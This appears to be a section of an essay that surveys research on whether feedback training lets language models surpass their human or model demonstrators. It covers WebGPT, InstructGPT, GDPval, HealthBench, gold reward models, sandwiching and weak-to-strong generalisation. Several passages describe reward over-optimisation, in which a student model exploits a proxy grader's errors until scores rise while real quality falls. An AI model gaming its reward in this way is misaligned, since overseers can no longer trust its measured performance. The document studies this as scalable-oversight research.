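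### Human demonstrations as the bar

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Hired labellers compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries to train a reward model, which was then used to train the summariser with PPO. Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the demonstrations.

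The team sampled from every model at temperature 0, the setting that had worked best, so a low temperature can't explain this lead. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, the 6.7B RLHF model still won about 65% of comparisons with the Reddit users' summaries.

The experiment has the same mismatch as Zephyr's recipe, except that people both wrote and judged the summaries. OpenAI paid and trained its labellers to judge carefully, while the Reddit users had written their summaries for free. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which they considered too expensive.

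Their tests on news articles show that human-written summaries can be a weak standard. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the human-written reference summary 5.54. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after a correction for length, so a program could beat the references on this dataset by copying three sentences. The team examined 20 cases where labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were probably the "highlights" from news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

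#### WebGPT

The demonstrators for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions, were a better standard for comparison. They were paid contractors who used the same browser as the model, and their instructions stressed much the same qualities that the judges later looked for. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest.

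| WebGPT version | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 answers | Paid demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 answers | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Best of 64 answers | SFT on the demonstrations | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | SFT on the demonstrations | 58% |

The same system did 13 points better against Reddit users than against paid demonstrators, although the judges and their instructions also differed.

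Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect imitation alone to exceed 50%. They add that imitation might still do so by producing a less noisy version of the demonstrators. Their other results suggest that it did not. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds that the SFT model beats a demonstrator are

$$\log\frac{0.56}{0.44}-\log\frac{0.68}{0.32}\approx 0.24-0.75=-0.51$$

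which corresponds to a win rate of about 37%. The same calculation gives the reinforcement-trained model about 45%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that reinforcement learning alone would not have brought WebGPT level with its demonstrators. The system passed them by choosing the best of 64 attempts, while each demonstrator wrote one answer.

The team also warns that the SFT baseline needs careful tuning. Tuning its temperature and number of training passes closed much of the gap the team first saw between SFT and reinforcement learning.

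#### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended RLHF from single tasks to general instructions. Their model, InstructGPT, was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. The demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) covered about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4% against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations.

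This is strong evidence that feedback improved the model beyond what it gained from imitating the contractors. It doesn't show that InstructGPT wrote better answers than the contractors did, because it was compared with a model that had copied them. The same contractors also wrote the demonstrations, gave the feedback and judged the results, so the model could have learned their particular tastes. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues recruited other labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

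### Why GPT-4 is a harder bar than a hurried person

A student model trained on a hurried person's answers can avoid many of that person's careless mistakes if it is sampled at a low temperature. This gives a student less of an advantage over GPT-4, which can also be sampled at a low temperature. GPT-3 was also pretrained on a lot of good writing before it was trained on contractors' answers, so it could produce some answers better than theirs for feedback to reinforce. A small model trained on GPT-4's answers produces far fewer that are better than its teacher's.

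Better answers are also harder to judge. When two OpenAI researchers compared summaries from the same RLHF model, they agreed about 65% of the time, against about 80% for the easiest comparisons. Suppose one answer really is better and each judge picks it independently with probability $q$. Two judges then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, so 65% agreement means that $q$ is about 0.77. With such a judge, a student that is better than its teacher on 60% of prompts would appear to win only

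$$0.6\times 0.77+0.4\times 0.23\approx 0.55$$

or 55% of them. Detecting this smaller lead takes more than three times as many prompts as a perfect judge would need.

In 2022 OpenAI also had no stronger model that could supply answers in place of its contractors. Many developers now have one, and they can't tell from a victory over contractors whether feedback would improve on that model's answers.

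### Comparisons with experts' work

Since 2025, developers have compared models with experienced professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own past work. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task would take an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

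BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, from 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, won or tied 47.6%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

The judges were not fully blind, since some could probably recognise a model by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The tasks also came with complete instructions, whereas much of a professional's work is finding out what a client wants.

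Medical advice shows a similar trend. OpenAI's HealthBench test uses a language model to grade answers against criteria written by doctors. In September 2024, doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a workspace built for clinicians. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, which may have inflated its score. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4, and the five other models in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored between 52.1 and 60.9.

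In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of doctors wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate human panel rated them alongside the models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors on every criterion, including accuracy and communication. This makes it unlikely that the HealthBench results are due only to a biased grader. However, OpenAI ran the comparison itself and uses doctors' feedback to shape how its models answer, so the models may have been trained towards the same standards the panel used to rate them.

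The finished models beat these doctors and professionals, who were not hurried. But, as with AI's new results in mathematics, the comparisons don't include a copy of the model without feedback training, so we can't tell from them what feedback contributed. Other factors can have a large effect. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional outside the clinicians' workspace and 11 points higher inside it. That gain is more than twice the model's lead over the doctors when it was outside the workspace. On GDPval, prompting GPT-5 to check its work more carefully raised its win rate by 5 points without further training.

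As models surpass the experts, the baseline may have to change again. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) was using GDPval tasks to compare new models with one another. This is close to testing whether a student beats its teacher, and it requires a judge who can tell two very good pieces of work apart.

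### Simulated feedback and gold rewards

An experiment that compares several training methods may need thousands of judgements per method, and expert judgements that take an hour each are too slow. Researchers therefore often use a model in place of human judges.

AlpacaFarm, which a team at Stanford released in 2023, simulates human labellers by giving different prompts to several OpenAI models, including GPT-4. The simulated labellers supply the training preferences and judge the finished models, so researchers can compare PPO with simpler methods cheaply and repeat the experiment. The team also reversed a quarter of the labellers' verdicts at random to make them less consistent. With real human feedback, long training against a reward model eventually made the answers worse, and the simulation reproduced this only with the less consistent labellers.

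The method assumes only that the simulated labellers rank training methods in the same order as people would, not that they agree with people about every answer. AlpacaFarm found that this mostly held when it repeated the comparisons with human labellers. The order could still be wrong when imitation is compared with feedback training, if the two appeal to the simulated labellers in different ways. AlpacaFarm also has the familiar mismatch between GPT-3.5 demonstrations, taken from the Alpaca dataset, and preferences that came partly from GPT-4.

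A "gold" reward model is one whose scores the researcher treats as the true measure of quality. A second reward model, called the proxy and usually weaker, learns from a limited number of gold judgements. The student trains on the proxy's scores, and the researcher tracks the gold score throughout. A gap between the two scores shows when the student has started to exploit the proxy's mistakes, which researchers call over-optimisation.

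Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same effect with human judges. As they trained summarisers harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. Each measurement required a new round of human comparisons, whereas a researcher with a gold model can measure every checkpoint without them.

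This convenience depends on treating the gold model as infallible. If the student learns to produce text that the gold model scores too highly, the result still counts as an improvement. The proxy may also learn another language model's preferences more easily than a person's, especially if the two models were trained on similar text. Gold rewards are therefore more reliable for studying how a proxy fails than for showing that a student writes better than its teacher.

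### Sandwiching

A sandwiching experiment uses two judges, one less capable than the model and one more capable. The first supervises the model's training, and the second checks the result. For example, people with no medical training could use a new method to teach a model to give medical advice, and doctors could then score the advice. If the doctors rate this model as highly as one that doctors trained, the method has made up for the trainers' lack of knowledge. Researchers hope such a method would still work once models are more capable than every available expert.

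The design guards against mistaking a model that has learned to please its trainers for one that gives better advice. The doctors may notice the difference when the trainers don't. But the experiment needs people more capable than the trainers, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk on supervising AI on hard tasks, points out that developers will eventually run out of such people.

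*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests deliberately damaging an answer of unknown quality as a partial substitute. The damaged version is almost certainly worse than the original, so we know which one a judge should choose. Stiennon and colleagues ran a test like this by swapping the roles of the people in human-written summaries. Their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. They also had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time, which exposed the model's bias towards length. A judge that passes these tests may still miss subtler flaws, and it is difficult to make artificial flaws look natural.

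Sandwiching also makes a matched demonstration baseline possible, because the more capable judge can usually write answers as well as score them.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the weaker human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. All the models came from the GPT-4 family. If the large model only copied its supervisor, it would score no higher. But it might do better, because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires and the labels only need to show it what is wanted.

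To measure this, the team trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of 0% means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 100% means that it reached the ceiling despite the mistakes in the small model's labels.

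| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or drawing inferences | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases when supervisor and student were similar in size |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

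On the language tasks, the team improved the result by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

The low figure for predicting preferences matters most for RLHF, since predicting preferences is the reward model's job. Suppose a weak judge is right about 62% of preferences and the ceiling is 72%. With a PGR of 10%, a large model that learns from the judge reaches only 63%. The figure is probably low because preferences between two answers depend on many considerations at once, which makes a weak judge's labels a less clear guide to what the large model should learn. Random errors in the human test labels can't explain it, because they would move all three accuracies towards 50% in the same proportion and leave the PGR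 unchanged.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models that outperform their human judges, but gives two reasons for caution. First, people differ from small language models, and in 2024 they could usually still tell which of two chatbot answers was better. Second, Burns and colleagues did not use their reward model to train anything. A low PGR for the reward model doesn't necessarily mean a poor final model, because a student can improve with an inaccurate critic if the errors are random, as Lee and colleagues showed with small critics.

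The experiment uses a strong student and a separate, weak supervisor, but all the training is imitation of labels. The gains on language tasks are further evidence that a student can surpass its teacher without feedback training. Testing whether rewards can improve a student further on open-ended writing requires a different experiment.

### Stories and research plans with a stronger model as the expert

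In May 2026, Ye and Benton ran an experiment on open-ended writing, reported in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, to get more from a small amount of expert feedback. A strong Claude model stood in for a scarce human expert, and its scores served as the gold reward.

| | Creative writing | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
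| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | A story of about 1,000 words | A plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment on a research proposal |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

In both settings the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The gains in the last row come from GRPO with the expert scoring every answer, on the order of 100,000 answers. With further training, the students' answers collapsed into repetitive patterns, so the team stopped the runs by hand and treated the score at that point as the ceiling.

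That much expert feedback would be impossible to collect from people. At the other extreme, the students trained on scores from models no stronger than themselves. Qwen3-8B graded its own stories and Haiku 4.5 its own plans, with the same instructions as the expert. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 of 39 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 of 18). Within a few hundred training steps, the students' scores from the weak grader were rising while their scores from the expert fell. The team used the expert to find the last checkpoint before the decline, so even these modest results needed some expert help.

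#### Teaching the weak grader

The main methods improve the weak grader with a limited amount of expert feedback. The student trains on the grader's scores for a while and then writes new answers, which the expert critiques. The grader learns from those critiques, and the cycle repeats.

Ye and Benton first tried changing only the grader's instructions. In the most successful version for stories, Opus compared its own critiques with the weak grader's and wrote a detailed marking scheme. They searched over 20 such schemes and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. Showing the grader complete expert critiques as examples mostly failed, though choosing different examples for each story prompt worked about as well as the marking schemes.

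The second approach was to fine-tune the grader on the expert's critiques, so that it learned to reason about an answer as the expert would.

| Method | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Automatic improvement of the student's prompt, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Marking schemes written by the expert | Up to 35%, with about a fiftieth of the expert samples | About 35%, with about a thirtieth |
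| Grader fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with as little as a twentieth | 100%, with about a tenth |
| Grader fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with about a third | 100% |

The fractions compare each method with training directly on the expert's scores. For research plans, the marking schemes did no better than the plain weak grader, and only fine-tuning clearly helped.

The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader that learned only to predict the expert's scores failed within 200 steps after every update, although it had as much data as the best version. A grader that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both. Updating the grader on the student's later stories also mattered. When the team restarted the student from the beginning, training against the updated graders recovered the full gap, but training against a grader that had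 seen only the original student's stories did not.

Ye and Benton also worked out when a weak grader's scores should help. Let $R$ be the expert's score for an answer, and let $A$ be the weak grader's score minus its average for other answers to the same prompt. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the expected change in the expert's score is approximately

$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}[R\,A]$$

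Suppose the expert gives three stories 40, 50 and 60 points. If the weak grader rates them −1, 0 and +1 relative to its average, the mean of $RA$ is 20/3, or about 6.7, and training should help. If it reverses those ratings, the mean is about −6.7 and training should do harm. Training can help even if the grader's scores differ from the expert's, as long as the two tend to prefer the same answers. In practice, the formula often predicted gains while the expert's scores were falling. One likely reason is that stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long, which a calculation for small steps doesn't capture.

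The paper covers two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, so differences of a few percentage points between methods may be noise. The advantage of fine-tuning over marking schemes is much larger.

#### The missing baseline

Ye and Benton did not train a student on the expert's own stories or plans. This doesn't affect their comparison of feedback methods, since all of them use the same ceiling and starting point. But it leaves the source of the 39-point and 18-point gains unclear, because Opus is much stronger than either student and training on its answers might have produced most of the same improvement.

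The baseline would have been cheap. Even the lightest fine-tuning recipe for stories required 3,000 critiques before the student's training began, six for each of the 500 prompts. Having Opus write a 1,000-word story probably costs about as much as having it read one and write a detailed critique, so the same budget would have bought several stories per prompt.

For stories, the lighter feedback recipe would gain about 31 points by recovering 80% of the gap. If SFT on Opus's stories gained 35 points, a developer with access to Opus should copy its stories instead. If SFT gained only 15, the student would clearly be learning something from feedback that it did not learn from copying. SFT followed by feedback might also beat the current ceiling, which is only the best score from one recipe that started without Opus's demonstrations.

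The gains don't show that the students surpassed their expert, either. After a 39-point improvement, Qwen3-8B's stories could still be better or worse than Opus's own. Opus was also both critic and evaluator, so part of the gain could reflect its taste. It was instructed to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, for example, which other readers might mind less.

Demonstrations may matter less in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate, where the expert is a human researcher. A researcher might need days to write an excellent experiment plan but only an hour to criticise one. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same argument about alignment research, that evaluating the work should be easier than doing it. Demonstrations would bring a model up to roughly the level of the researchers who wrote them, and their judgements could then take it further.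 With Opus as the expert, however, good demonstrations are easy to obtain and much better than the student's own work. Copying is most likely to match feedback under these conditions, as it did with GPT-4.

The team could separate improvement from imitation by training a matched baseline on Opus's answers, then continuing to train from that checkpoint with Opus's feedback. Human experts, or at least a model from another family, would compare both students with each other and with Opus.
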